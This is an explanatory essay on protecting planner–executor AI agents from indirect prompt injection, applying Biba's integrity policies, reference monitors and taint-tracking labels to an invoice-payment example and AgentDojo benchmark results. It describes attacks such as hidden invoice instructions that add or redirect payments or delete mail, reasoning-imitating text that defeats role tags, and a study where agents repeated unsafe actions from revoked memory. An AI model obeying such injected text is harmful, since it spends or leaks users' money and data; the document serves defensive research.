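# Integrity levels in planner–executor agent systems: keeping untrusted content away from privileged actions

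## How untrusted content reaches privileged actions

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools, then carries out the tool calls the model generates. The tools might search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or transfer money. Strangers write much of the content these tools return, and they can put instructions in it. Prompt injection occurs when someone places instructions in content an agent reads and the model follows them. It is indirect when the content is not the user's own message. Prompt injection can make an agent mail out the user's files or empty an account, while a chatbot without tools can only produce bad text.

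In computer security, integrity means roughly that people with no authority over a system cannot influence what it does. Researchers have built integrity models for operating systems since the 1970s, and several groups now apply them to agents. They split the agent into a planner, which decides which steps to take for a user's task, and executors, which carry out those steps. An executor may be a tool, a model call or a second agent. The researchers hope that untrusted content can pass through the executors without influencing which steps the planner orders.

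### The agent loop

Most agents run some version of a loop that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. The program keeps a conversation history, a list of messages each labeled with the role of whoever produced it: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person's request, assistant for the model, and tool for whatever a tool returned. At each turn, the program joins the whole history into one string and passes it to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. For a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the history and repeats the loop.

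The model only produces text, and ordinary code decides whether to run the call that the text describes. In the simplest agents, the code runs every call without any check. The code then adds the result of each call, such as the body of an email, to the same history as the user's request. At the next turn, the model processes both as a single stream of tokens, or word fragments.

Developers put each message inside tags that name its role, and they train the model to rank the roles, with tool output at the bottom, to be used but never obeyed. These tags are weaker than they look. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal states to measure which role a model assigns to a stretch of text. The training texts were identical apart from their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers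 then wrapped an entire conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, in user tags. The classifier still gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own, the same as under the correct tags. The style of the text had outweighed its tag, which helps attackers because they can imitate a style even when they cannot write tags.

Training helps against familiar attacks. In a test of whether a web page could make an agent upload a secret file, most of the models, which were OpenAI models from 2025, resisted a plain injected command at least 98% of the time. When Ye and colleagues added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. Newer models may well resist this particular attack better, but nobody can predict what the next one will be.

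### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage into French, would instead follow an instruction in the passage. Willison (2022) wrote up the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and named the problem after SQL injection, a much older flaw that the industry knows how to fix.

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a program lets a clerk type a supplier's name and pastes that name into the middle of a query. If the name contains SQL syntax, the database executes it as part of the query, because nothing marks where the programmer's text ends and the clerk's begins. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the query's structure before the name is filled in, so nothing in the name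 can become a command. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered parameterised queries since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers from two US agencies, CISA and the FBI. The flaw, called SQL injection, persists where programmers don't use them, and it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

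Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference between SQL and prompts to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser separate code from data, but natural language has no grammar that marks some sentences as instructions to the machine and others as material to work on. An honest invoice may contain the sentence "Please pay £480 to the account below by Friday", which is grammatically an instruction but is data for the agent's purposes. A dishonest request further down the same email can have the same form. The two differ in whether the user wanted them, which a parser cannot determine from syntax. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a fellow engineer who makes a similar point that SQL injection is a syntactic error and can be fixed by correcting the syntax,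 whereas prompt injection involves no such error.

Another difference is that a database can look up the supplier's name while treating it as an opaque string, whereas people give an email to a language model so that the model will interpret it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. A model only ever predicts the next token, and prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, an old name for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He advises putting deterministic limits around what the system can do. That seems right to me, but it leaves open what those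 limits should be.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Research on agent defences has largely settled on one threat model. In Narisetty and colleagues' version, the attacker writes the content of at least one channel the agent reads, such as email, web pages, files or the output of other agents. The attacker also knows how the system works, including the defence, and can refine an attack against it. The user's request, the model's weights and the code that enforces the defence are out of the attacker's reach. Costa and colleagues add that the attacker may be able to watch the effects of some tool calls, which matters for leaks.

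Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, assumes an even stronger attacker, who can choose which pieces of content the model treats as instructions. This assumption is useful because a proof that holds under it does not depend on how well the model was trained. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives engineers a rougher version of the assumption, which is that an injection can make an agent do anything the agent can do at a user's request.

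The most questionable assumption is that the user can be trusted. People paste text they have not read, and when a user pastes an attacker's paragraph into a request, that paragraph gains the user's authority.

### A check outside the model

If the model cannot reliably identify the source of the instructions it follows, something else has to check its consequential actions, which are tool calls with effects that matter, such as a payment, a message or a deletion. A reference monitor is code outside the model that checks every action against a policy before it happens.

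The idea of a reference monitor comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel required the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel then checked Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

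A second language model that guards the first does no better by these standards, because the text it inspects can change its output and nobody can test it exhaustively. A few hundred lines of ordinary code at the point where the agent calls its tools are much more likely to meet them.

Anderson's monitor could base its decision on the user on whose behalf a program ran. An agent's monitor needs more information, because a request to pay £480 looks the same whether the user or an attacker prompted it. Integrity levels help distinguish these cases by ranking how far one can trust that no attacker has shaped a piece of data or a component. A label attached to a piece of data records its level and, in some systems, who may read it. Labels let the monitor check where a request came from as well as what it would do.

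### Paying Bob's invoice

In an example from Dongol, a user tells an agent to "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email". The task takes three steps and is small enough to follow through every design.

| Step | What the user's request fixes | What the mailbox or email supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Find the email | Bob as sender; the latest message | Which message that turns out to be |
| Read the invoice | That there is an invoice to look for | Payee, account number, amount |
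| Pay | One payment, from the user's account | Payee, account number, amount |

Only the last step, the payment, is consequential, and every argument that specifies it comes from the email. The attacker may be Bob, someone who has broken into Bob's account, or a supplier whose invoice Bob forwarded in good faith.

An attacker who writes the invoice can hide instructions in it that tell the agent to make a second payment or to delete the email afterwards. Both add an action that the user never requested. The attacker can also redirect the payment that the user did request, either with an instruction to change the payee or by simply naming themselves in the payee field. Even a perfect detector of injected instructions would let the second kind of invoice through, because it contains no instruction.

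Some systems have a record of the correct payee. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a banking assistant on an invoice that the bank's records register to Contoso Ltd, while the attacker controls only a free-text note on the invoice. In one run the assistant read the invoice, selected someone called Alice as the payee and asked the user to confirm. A monitor could have compared that choice with the vendor on record. In the case of Bob's email there is no such record, unless the user already keeps Bob's account details somewhere.

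An agent asked to make a payment using details in Bob's email must let the email set some of the payment's arguments while preventing it from influencing anything else. Classical integrity rules this out because it forbids untrusted data from influencing any consequential action. Dongol points out that a useful agent violates classical integrity by design, since it pays the amount an invoice states. David C recommends a version of the policy in which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. Under this version, an agent that has read Bob's email can do only what Bob may do, so it cannot make the payment, because Bob has no right to spend the user's money. The user could type in the payee and the amount instead, but that would leave little for the agent to do.

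### AgentDojo, the common test

Most of the designs report results on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments. Each has working tools, dummy data and places where a test can insert hostile text. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task, meaning an attacker's goal, in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
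|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, which is essentially the same as the invoice task. Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the environment afterward, for instance to check whether money moved. A language model would be a poor judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

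The benchmark reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate means little without the two utility metrics, because an agent that refuses every task gets a perfect score of zero.

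Results on Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark depend as much on the attack as on the defence. Against GPT-4o, one generic injected message succeeded in 45.8% of cases, but only 23.2% when it addressed the user by the wrong name. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore intended the benchmark to include new attacks aimed at particular defences, though many later results rely on a fixed set of attacks.

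One of their own defences had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted data, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked mainly because many user tasks only read data, while the attacks need to write it. However, in 17% of the pairs of user task and attack, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Bob's invoice has the same problem because the agent needs the payment tool to do its task.

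Scores from different years are not always comparable. The benchmark has grown, partly because its maintainers merged extra Workspace attacks from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs. Some cases are also faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in the bill-paying task, the injected text can overwrite the bill. The agent then fails because it has no amount to pay, and the failure is wrongly attributed to the defence.

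*AgentDyn* (2026), a rival benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases, makes a more serious criticism. It argues that existing benchmarks lack both helpful instructions in third-party content and tasks that force an agent to plan as it goes. Such benchmarks don't penalise a defence for ignoring every instruction it finds in data. In real use, that defence would make an agent much less useful, because people often want an agent to act on other people's requests, such as invoices.

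## Biba's integrity rules applied to a planner and its executors

The classical rule that untrusted data must not influence a consequential action comes from K. J. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted a secure version of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer. Earlier models had covered secrecy, or who may read data, but Biba also wanted to control who may change it. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes, which anyone may safely read but few people should be able to edit, because military logistics programs would depend on it in an emergency.

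Biba proposed several integrity policies, which later writers sometimes conflate. Narisetty and colleagues, for instance, combine a ban on reading low-integrity data with a rule that lowers the integrity level of any subject that reads it. Biba kept these as separate policies, and they affect an agent differently. If the payee of an invoice is named only in low-integrity data, a planner under the ban is still allowed to pay but cannot find out whom to pay, whereas under the second rule it can read the name but then loses its permission to pay.

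### Subjects, objects and levels

In Biba's model, subjects are the active parts of a computer system, such as running programs, and objects are passive stores of information, such as files. Every subject and object has an integrity level. The levels are partially ordered by ≤, so two levels may be incomparable. Any set of levels has a greatest lower bound, written min. Biba built each level from a class, which reflects how much damage unauthorised changes could do, and a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. Two levels, high and low, are enough for most purposes here.

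A subject observes an object when it tests information in the object and its own later state depends on the result. It modifies an object when it changes the object in a way that a later observation could detect. It invokes another subject when it asks that subject for a service. Invocation changes the state of the invoked subject, so Biba treats it as a special case of modification.

Biba also counts running a program as observing it, because the subject gets its instructions by reading the file. A text editor can display a virus without running it, but a language model cannot reliably read text without following the instructions in it.

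### Three policies

Here il(s) is the integrity level of a subject s, and il(o) is the integrity level of an object o. Under all three of Biba's main policies, s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), and s may invoke another subject t only if il(t) ≤ il(s). A low subject therefore cannot modify a high object or invoke a high subject. The policies differ only in what happens when a subject reads an object.

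| Policy | May s observe o? | Level of s afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | Always | min(il(s), il(o)) |
| Ring | Always | Unchanged |
| Strict integrity | Only if il(s) ≤ il(o) | Unchanged |

The low-water mark is the lowest level a subject has read so far. The subject's level falls to that level and never rises. The ring policy is named after a protection mechanism in the Multics hardware.

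According to *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, the ring policy relies on subjects to process their inputs correctly, while the other two policies account for inputs that contaminate the subjects that read them. Prompt injection is this kind of contamination, so language models do not meet the ring policy's assumption.

### The information-transfer theorem

Biba proved that under strict integrity or the low-water mark, information cannot pass from one object to another of higher integrity. He defined an information transfer path as a chain of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and subjects s₁, …, sₙ in which each subject sᵢ observes oᵢ and then modifies oᵢ₊₁. If such a path exists, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁), where il(o) is the integrity level of object o.

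Under strict integrity, sᵢ can observe oᵢ only if il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ), and it can modify oᵢ₊₁ only if il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ). Hence il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ) at every step, so by transitivity no later object has a higher integrity level than the first.

Under the low-water mark, once sᵢ has observed oᵢ, the level of sᵢ is at most il(oᵢ). The level cannot rise again, so when sᵢ later modifies oᵢ₊₁, that object's level is also at most il(oᵢ), and the same chain follows. Biba assumes that each subject reads before it writes, because an earlier write cannot contain anything the subject has yet to read.

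The ring policy has no rule linking il(sᵢ) to il(oᵢ), so the proof fails. A high-integrity subject can read a low-integrity file and copy it into a high-integrity one.

The proof does not depend on how a subject works internally, so the theorem also holds for a language model, provided that a reference monitor enforces the rules on every read, write and call.

Biba's rules address only the influence of low-integrity data. Biba assumed that somebody had checked each subject before giving it a level, and he warned that these policies do little about accidental errors. A high-integrity planner that has read only the user's request can still make up an account number.

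### What the rules allow a planner to delegate

Suppose a high-integrity planner P invokes a low-integrity executor E to carry out a step that involves reading a stranger's email. The invocation rule allows this because il(E) ≤ il(P). All three policies forbid the reverse, so E cannot invoke P or a payment tool at P's level, whatever the email causes it to attempt.

Under Biba's invocation rule, a planner P cannot make an ordinary function call to an executor E at a different integrity level. Biba describes a call that returns as two invocations. The caller signals the other subject and waits, and that subject later signals the caller to resume. Each must be allowed to invoke the other, which requires both il(E) ≤ il(P) and il(P) ≤ il(E), so their levels must be equal. Biba also requires, in general, that a subject not learn whether its invocation succeeded. A planner can therefore start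 work in a lower-integrity executor but, unlike in the usual agent loop, cannot get an answer back.

The planner could instead look for the answer in a shared file. E can write its report only at its own level or below, so P would observe low-integrity data by opening it. Strict integrity forbids P from opening the file. The low-water-mark policy lets P read the report but lowers P to the report's level. The ring policy lets P read it and keep its level, and leaves P to decide how much to trust it.

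Raising the executor's integrity level does not help. Strict integrity would then stop the executor from reading the email. The low-water mark policy would let it read the email but then lower its level, so its report would again be low-integrity. The ring policy would let it read the email and still write a high-integrity report, which is worse because the planner would receive the attacker's text labeled high-integrity.

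### The invoice under each policy

Suppose that, for the task "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email", the user's request, the planner, the payment tool and the bank account have high integrity, while Bob's email, the executor that reads mail and its report have low integrity. Under every policy, the planner first reads the request and invokes the mail executor, which reads the email and writes a report with the payee, account number and amount.

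Under strict integrity, the reference monitor blocks the planner from opening the report. The planner may still use the payment tool but has no payment details to enter. It can ask the user for them, since the user's answer would have high integrity.

Under the low-water-mark policy, the planner's integrity level drops to low when it reads the report. The planner then has everything else it needs to make the payment, but it isn't permitted to do so because the payment tool has a higher integrity level.

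Only the ring policy allows the invoice to be paid, but if an attacker wrote the payee field, it also allows the money to go to the attacker. Biba expected each subject to validate what it reads, but here the validator would be either a language model that has just read the attacker's text or code that has no record to check the account number against.

A more sophisticated policy would have the same problem if it satisfied the theorem. Paying the invoice creates an information transfer path from the email to the bank account, so the account's level must be no higher than the email's. Lowering the account to the email's level would meet this requirement, but it would also let the mail executor write to the account directly.

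A middle level helps a little. Suppose the user trusts Bob with small sums and opens a separate account with £500 in it. An administrator could assign the middle level to that account, its payment tool, Bob's authenticated emails and the executor that reads them. Under the low-water mark, the planner would fall only to the middle level and could still pay a £480 bill. An attacker who broke into Bob's email would also be writing at the middle level, and could steal at most £500.

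Levels also don't prevent harm within a single level. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to delete the email afterwards, a low executor can follow it, because all three policies let a low subject modify a low object. Biba set an object's level by the damage that sabotaging it could do, and by that standard the user's mail may deserve a high level. But strangers write its contents, so it has to be labeled low to protect whoever reads it. The simplest solution is to give the mail executor no delete tool.

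### Biba's own verdict

Biba said the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. Every read can shrink the set of objects a program may write to, which makes general-purpose programs awkward to write. A program can lose write access to files it needs and cannot regain it without restarting. Strict integrity is easier to use in this respect, because a program that is denied a read keeps its level and can continue.

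Biba recommended strict integrity for Multics, arguing that it gave the greatest practicable protection and was simple enough for people to understand and verify. He conceded that some users would find it too cumbersome and suggested that they use the ring policy instead, relying on their own checks against contaminated input. For environments facing little threat, he offered an audit version of the low-water mark, which records how far low-integrity data may have corrupted each object but blocks nothing. An agent under this version would pay Bob's invoice and mark the payment as possibly corrupted, which would help an investigator but not prevent the loss.

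Strict integrity is also cumbersome for agents. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies the ban on reading low-integrity data to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A screen mixes trusted and untrusted content, and an agent that treated the whole screen as untrusted would keep its integrity but be useless.

### LOMAC: the low-water mark on Linux

Some operating-system developers chose the low-water mark despite Biba's advice, because it lets existing programs run. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a module that adds it to standard Linux systems. Earlier projects had shown that strong access controls were possible on such systems, but few people adopted them, which Fraser thought was probably because they caused trouble. He wanted a module that needed no configuration and that ordinary users would hardly notice.

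LOMAC has two integrity levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, while users' files and downloads are low. Network interfaces also count as low, so a web browser or server drops to low as soon as it receives anything from the network. Files never change level. A process can drop but never rise, and its children start at its current level. A low process cannot modify high files or send signals to high processes, even if it runs as root, the Linux administrator account, which can normally do anything.

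LOMAC cannot distinguish a program that still works properly after reading low-integrity data from one that an attacker has taken over, so it demotes both. Similarly, once a planner has read an email, an agent's monitor cannot tell whether an attacker has taken over the planner.

Some programs have to break the rule to work. The system logger copies messages from low processes into a high log file, and the program that sets up a network connection changes high configuration files on the instructions of a remote server. Fraser put both on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demotes. He added the secure login program, which is needed to administer the machine remotely, and a small tool for copying downloaded updates into the high area, presumably after an administrator has checked them. If an attacker takes over one of these programs while it runs at the high level, LOMAC will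 not stop the damage.

*Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* (Li, Mao and Chen, 2007) narrows such exceptions. In its Linux system, the login program keeps its integrity level when it receives network traffic, but loses it if it reads a low-integrity file or takes data from a low-integrity process. Similarly, an executor might keep its level when it reads the bank's own records and lose it when it reads anything else.

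Fraser also gave up some protection for convenience. An earlier version of LOMAC had three levels, which protected some of the users' own files, but people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels. The chief scientist at Fraser's laboratory ran the two-level version for 11 days without noticing it, though he was using his workstation only lightly. The two-level version does not stop one low process from damaging another or from destroying a user's documents.

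### Self-revocation

The behaviour that Biba disliked soon appeared in LOMAC's early prototypes. Fraser (2000) gives an example in *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, an email to security developers for the FreeBSD operating system. An administrator at the high level asks for a list of running processes and sends it through a pipe, a channel between two programs, to a second program that displays it. The listing program reads some low-integrity system information, so LOMAC demotes the program. The pipe is still high, so the program can no longer write to it, and the administrator sees no output.

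In *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call this problem self-revocation, where a program loses access to something it has already opened because of what it read afterwards. Most programs cope when the system refuses to open a file, but they are not ready for a refusal halfway through writing one, so they may crash or leave the file incomplete.

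Fraser's solution was to treat all the processes in one job as a single subject. When one process drops to a lower integrity level, the others drop with it, so data can pass through the pipes between them. This worked for commands people typed but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs.

IBM's SLIM, another Linux module, instead demoted a process that read an untrusted file and tried to withdraw its write access to more trusted files. Linux cannot always do this safely once a file is open. In those cases, SLIM refused the read that would have caused the demotion, as Zohar explained in *Re: mprotect abuse in slim* (2007). Users might find this annoying, but it happened in only a few cases in testing.

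Sze and colleagues at Stony Brook University turned early refusal into a general method. When a program tries to open a low-integrity file, their module checks whether demoting the program would cut it off from something it is already using. If so, the module refuses to open the file. Otherwise, the program can read the file and is demoted. The module tracks the actual flow of information between programs instead of grouping them by job, so it also handles sockets, a type of connection that LOMAC's method did not cover, according to the project's page, Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*. It slowed the system by only a few percent.

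The opposite failure is that a demoted program can keep access it should have lost. Fraser acknowledged that a process could get around LOMAC by mapping a file into its memory and then changing the file without going through the operating system. In the version documented in DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4*, the system can revoke such mappings when it demotes a process. Agents have equivalents, such as a background job or scheduled payment that a planner set up at high integrity and can still alter after being demoted.

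### Which remedies work for an agent

Refusing the read also works well for agents, because they can get stuck halfway through a task just as programs do. Suppose the planner opens a draft payment to Bob and then reads the email to find the amount. Under the low-water mark, it can now neither submit the draft nor cancel it. If the monitor refuses the read instead, the planner can cancel the draft or ask the user for the amount. Deciding when to refuse is harder. An operating system has a list of the files a program has open, but an agent's monitor would need a record of the actions the planner still intends to take, and the usual agent loop doesn't keep one.

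Demoting a whole job at once works badly for a planner and its executor. It would let the executor's report reach the planner only by lowering the planner to the executor's integrity level, which the split between them was meant to prevent.

A language model cannot join a list of trusted programs on the same terms as a system logger, because people can inspect the logger's code and limit what its input can make it do. A planner whose integrity level never fell, even after it read untrusted content, would be operating under the ring policy.

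Biba saw starting again as the only way to recover, and this is much easier for an agent than for an ordinary program. A planner's memory of a task is mostly its conversation history, which the surrounding software can discard and replace with a new one containing only the user's request. In one design that Dongol analyses, the monitor withdraws certain tools once the model has read untrusted content and restores them only in a fresh session. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) similarly proposes letting a contaminated model continue to summarise or classify text, while the system blocks its high-risk actions or sends them for approval until someone resets its context or a procedure outside the model clears it.

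Restarting the planner helps only if it no longer needs what it read. A restart would work for an agent told to summarise the news and then pay the rent. It fails for Bob's invoice because the new planner is allowed to use the payment tool but no longer has the payee and the amount, and giving it those details would contaminate it again.

A restart can also leave in place data that should have been cleared. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory systems still returned a policy after it had been revoked. In 62 runs, the first agent acted unsafely and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question about operations, repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those runs. Saved checkpoints are another risk because they can restore old state. *ClawMMU* (2026), which applies the low-water mark to agents' memory, notes that earlier operating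 systems with integrity labels did not have to deal with this problem.

*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a stricter restart, in which the system builds the new context only from permitted items, such as the trusted task, verified claims and structured notes on why it rejected the last attempt. This seems safer than editing the old context, where one missed sentence could carry the attack into the new attempt.

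An agent can often avoid lowering its integrity level by having another agent read the untrusted data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a subagent reads the data, drops to the privileges of the data's source, and returns its result in a sealed, labeled package. The outer agent keeps its level as long as it doesn't open the package, and it can pass the package to a tool that checks the label before acting on the contents.

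Zhou and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The four models they used resisted all 105 standard attacks even without a policy, so the researchers simulated a worst case in which any subagent that read an injection carried it out. Up to 42% of injections then succeeded without the policy, depending on the model, but none succeeded with it in 735 attempts per model. With the policy, the agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks under attack, compared with 67% to 76% without it. The zero success rate for injections is more informative than most security scores because the test assumed that the models would obey the attacker.

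With Bob's invoice, the subagent would return the payee and the amount in a sealed package, which the planner could pass to the payment tool without lowering its own integrity level. But the payment tool has high integrity and the package has low integrity, so under strict integrity the tool could not open it. Someone still has to decide when a payment may use details from an email.

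## Taint tracking through a language model

Biba gave integrity levels to programs and files. Taint tracking labels individual pieces of data, and the label follows the data whenever a program copies it or combines it with something else. The account number in Bob's email would still carry the email's label when it reached the payment tool. This works in ordinary software because we can trace which values went into each result, but we can't trace a language model's output to specific parts of its input in the same way. Most research on taint tracking for agents tries to deal with this problem.

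### Label lattices

Data with several sources needs a single label. The usual method, which Dorothy Denning published in 1976, arranges labels in a lattice, a set with a partial order ⊑ ("may flow to") in which any two labels a and b have a least upper bound a ⊔ b, called their join. Anything made from data labeled a and data labeled b gets the label a ⊔ b, the lowest label that both may flow to.

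The smallest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data may flow only to places labeled untrusted. T ⊔ T is T and every other join is U, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Biba used the same rule with the order reversed, putting high integrity at the top and taking the minimum instead of the join.

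Costa and colleagues also describe a finer lattice, in which a label is the set of people who could have written the data and the join is set union. A payment request that draws on the user's message and Bob's email would have the label {user, Bob}. If Bob had forwarded a supplier's invoice, the set would also include the supplier. A policy could then treat Bob differently from a stranger, which it cannot do with only the labels T and U.

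A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If the user and an accountant may read a bank statement, and the user and Bob may read an email, only the user may read a text that draws on both. A system can track integrity and confidentiality together by pairing their labels and joining each half separately. In the simplest such product, (T, public) is at the bottom and may flow anywhere, while (U, secret) is at the top and is the most restricted.

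### The agent loop with labels

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these labels into a planner called FIDES. The full version also hides untrusted tool results from the model by storing them in variables, but they first define a basic planner that keeps everything in one conversation history. This shows what taint tracking does by itself. The basic planner's loop runs as follows.

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally enter the history with the label (T, public).
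2. The program sends the history to the model. The reply takes the join of the labels of every message in the history and of the tool descriptions.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the tool's name and every argument inherit the reply's label. A reference monitor checks the call against a policy before the tool runs.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the call's labels and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. Any stored data the tool may have changed takes this label too.
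5. The program adds the result to the history, joins the result's label into the history's label, and returns to step 2.

Untrusted labels enter with the tool results. A tool can label each field separately, so an email might arrive with an untrusted body but a trusted sender address, which the mail server has authenticated. The basic planner loses this distinction when it adds the email to its history, because the whole history has only one label.

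Labels on stored data matter when an agent works over several sessions. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that saves each file's label with it, so a command that opens the file days later still inherits its taint.

The policy for consequential actions is short. Let ℓ₀ be the integrity label of the tool's name and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the integrity labels of its arguments. The monitor permits the call only if

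ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

Under the first policy, untrusted data must not have influenced the choice of tool or anything the agent passes to it. A second policy protects secrets by allowing an argument into a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the argument. This limits what an injected instruction can leak, but does not stop prompt injection on its own.

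Here is the invoice task under the first policy.

| Event | Integrity label of the event | Label of the history afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email | T | T |
| The model requests a mailbox search, and the monitor allows it | T | T |
| The mailbox returns Bob's email | U | U |
| The model requests a payment of £480 to the account in the email | U | U |

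The payment tool's name, the payee, the account number and the amount are all labeled U, so their join is U and the monitor blocks the payment. It would also block a second payment triggered by a hidden instruction in the email, because that payment would have the same labels.

The history's label behaves like Biba's low-water mark, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose the user had also asked the agent to pay the rent and had typed in the landlord's account number and the amount. The monitor would allow the payment before the agent opened Bob's email but block it afterwards, even though the email had nothing to do with the rent.

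### One untrusted message taints everything after it

The monitor blocks the rent payment because it cannot determine that the email was irrelevant. When a line of ordinary code adds a price and a tax, an analysis tool can identify both as sources of the total. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a call to a language model as a boundary that no existing program analysis can cross. Values go into a prompt, the model processes them opaquely, and they come out as code, a database query or plain text.

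A model generates each token from all the text before it, so any message in the history could have affected any part of the reply. Without further evidence, the only safe choice is to give the reply the joined labels of all those messages. This is far too cautious in many cases, because untrusted labels spread to data that no attacker has influenced. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) call this problem by an older name, label creep, in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Recent systems still allow it. *Flowsh*, for instance, joins the label of every command input into the labels of the command's outputs, whether or not that input had any influence.

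Costa and colleagues measured how much this reduces task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks the basic planner completed, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | No attack, no policy | No attack, with policy | Under attack, no policy | Under attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 62.8 | 43.4 |
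| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 66.4 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 84.0 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 67.6 | 9.5 |

When environments are weighted by their number of tasks, utility without attacks falls from about 82% to 41%, but successful injections fall from 152 to 0. AgentDojo's own defence, in which the model picks its tools before reading anything untrusted, let 20 injections through in the same test.

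The travel tasks show no drop in performance because many of them use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context, provided no secrets leak. The small rise from 70.0 to 73.0 is within the variation between runs. Performance on the banking tasks drops sharply because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file blocks most of the actions that would come next.

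The zero depends partly on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data and scored the attacks. They labeled a field untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could enter under a trusted label. A real deployment would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also corrected the benchmark's scores by hand, discounting about 20 attacks that its automatic scorer had counted as successes with the policy on. In some, the monitor had blocked the call. In others, the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message with no links. In the rest, the attack had altered some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. An attacker who only wants the user to read a false summary can therefore still succeed. The test does show that the monitor stops the actions its policy forbids, even when the model attempts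 them.

### Working out which inputs mattered

An agent could stay more useful if it carried over only the labels of the inputs that influenced a reply. This requires estimating that influence, and a bad estimate could lead the agent to label an attacker's text as trusted. RTBAS and permissive propagation address this by removing the inputs judged irrelevant and having the model reply without them. AgentArmor keeps the original reply and relies on the estimate.

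#### RTBAS: screen, then redact

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the history into labeled regions, such as a message or one field of a tool result. Before each step, a screener picks out the regions that the next reply seems to need, and the system joins their labels to form the reply's label. It then blanks out every region whose label is more restrictive than the reply's, and the model generates its tool call from what remains. If the policy does not allow a call with that label, the system asks the user to confirm it.

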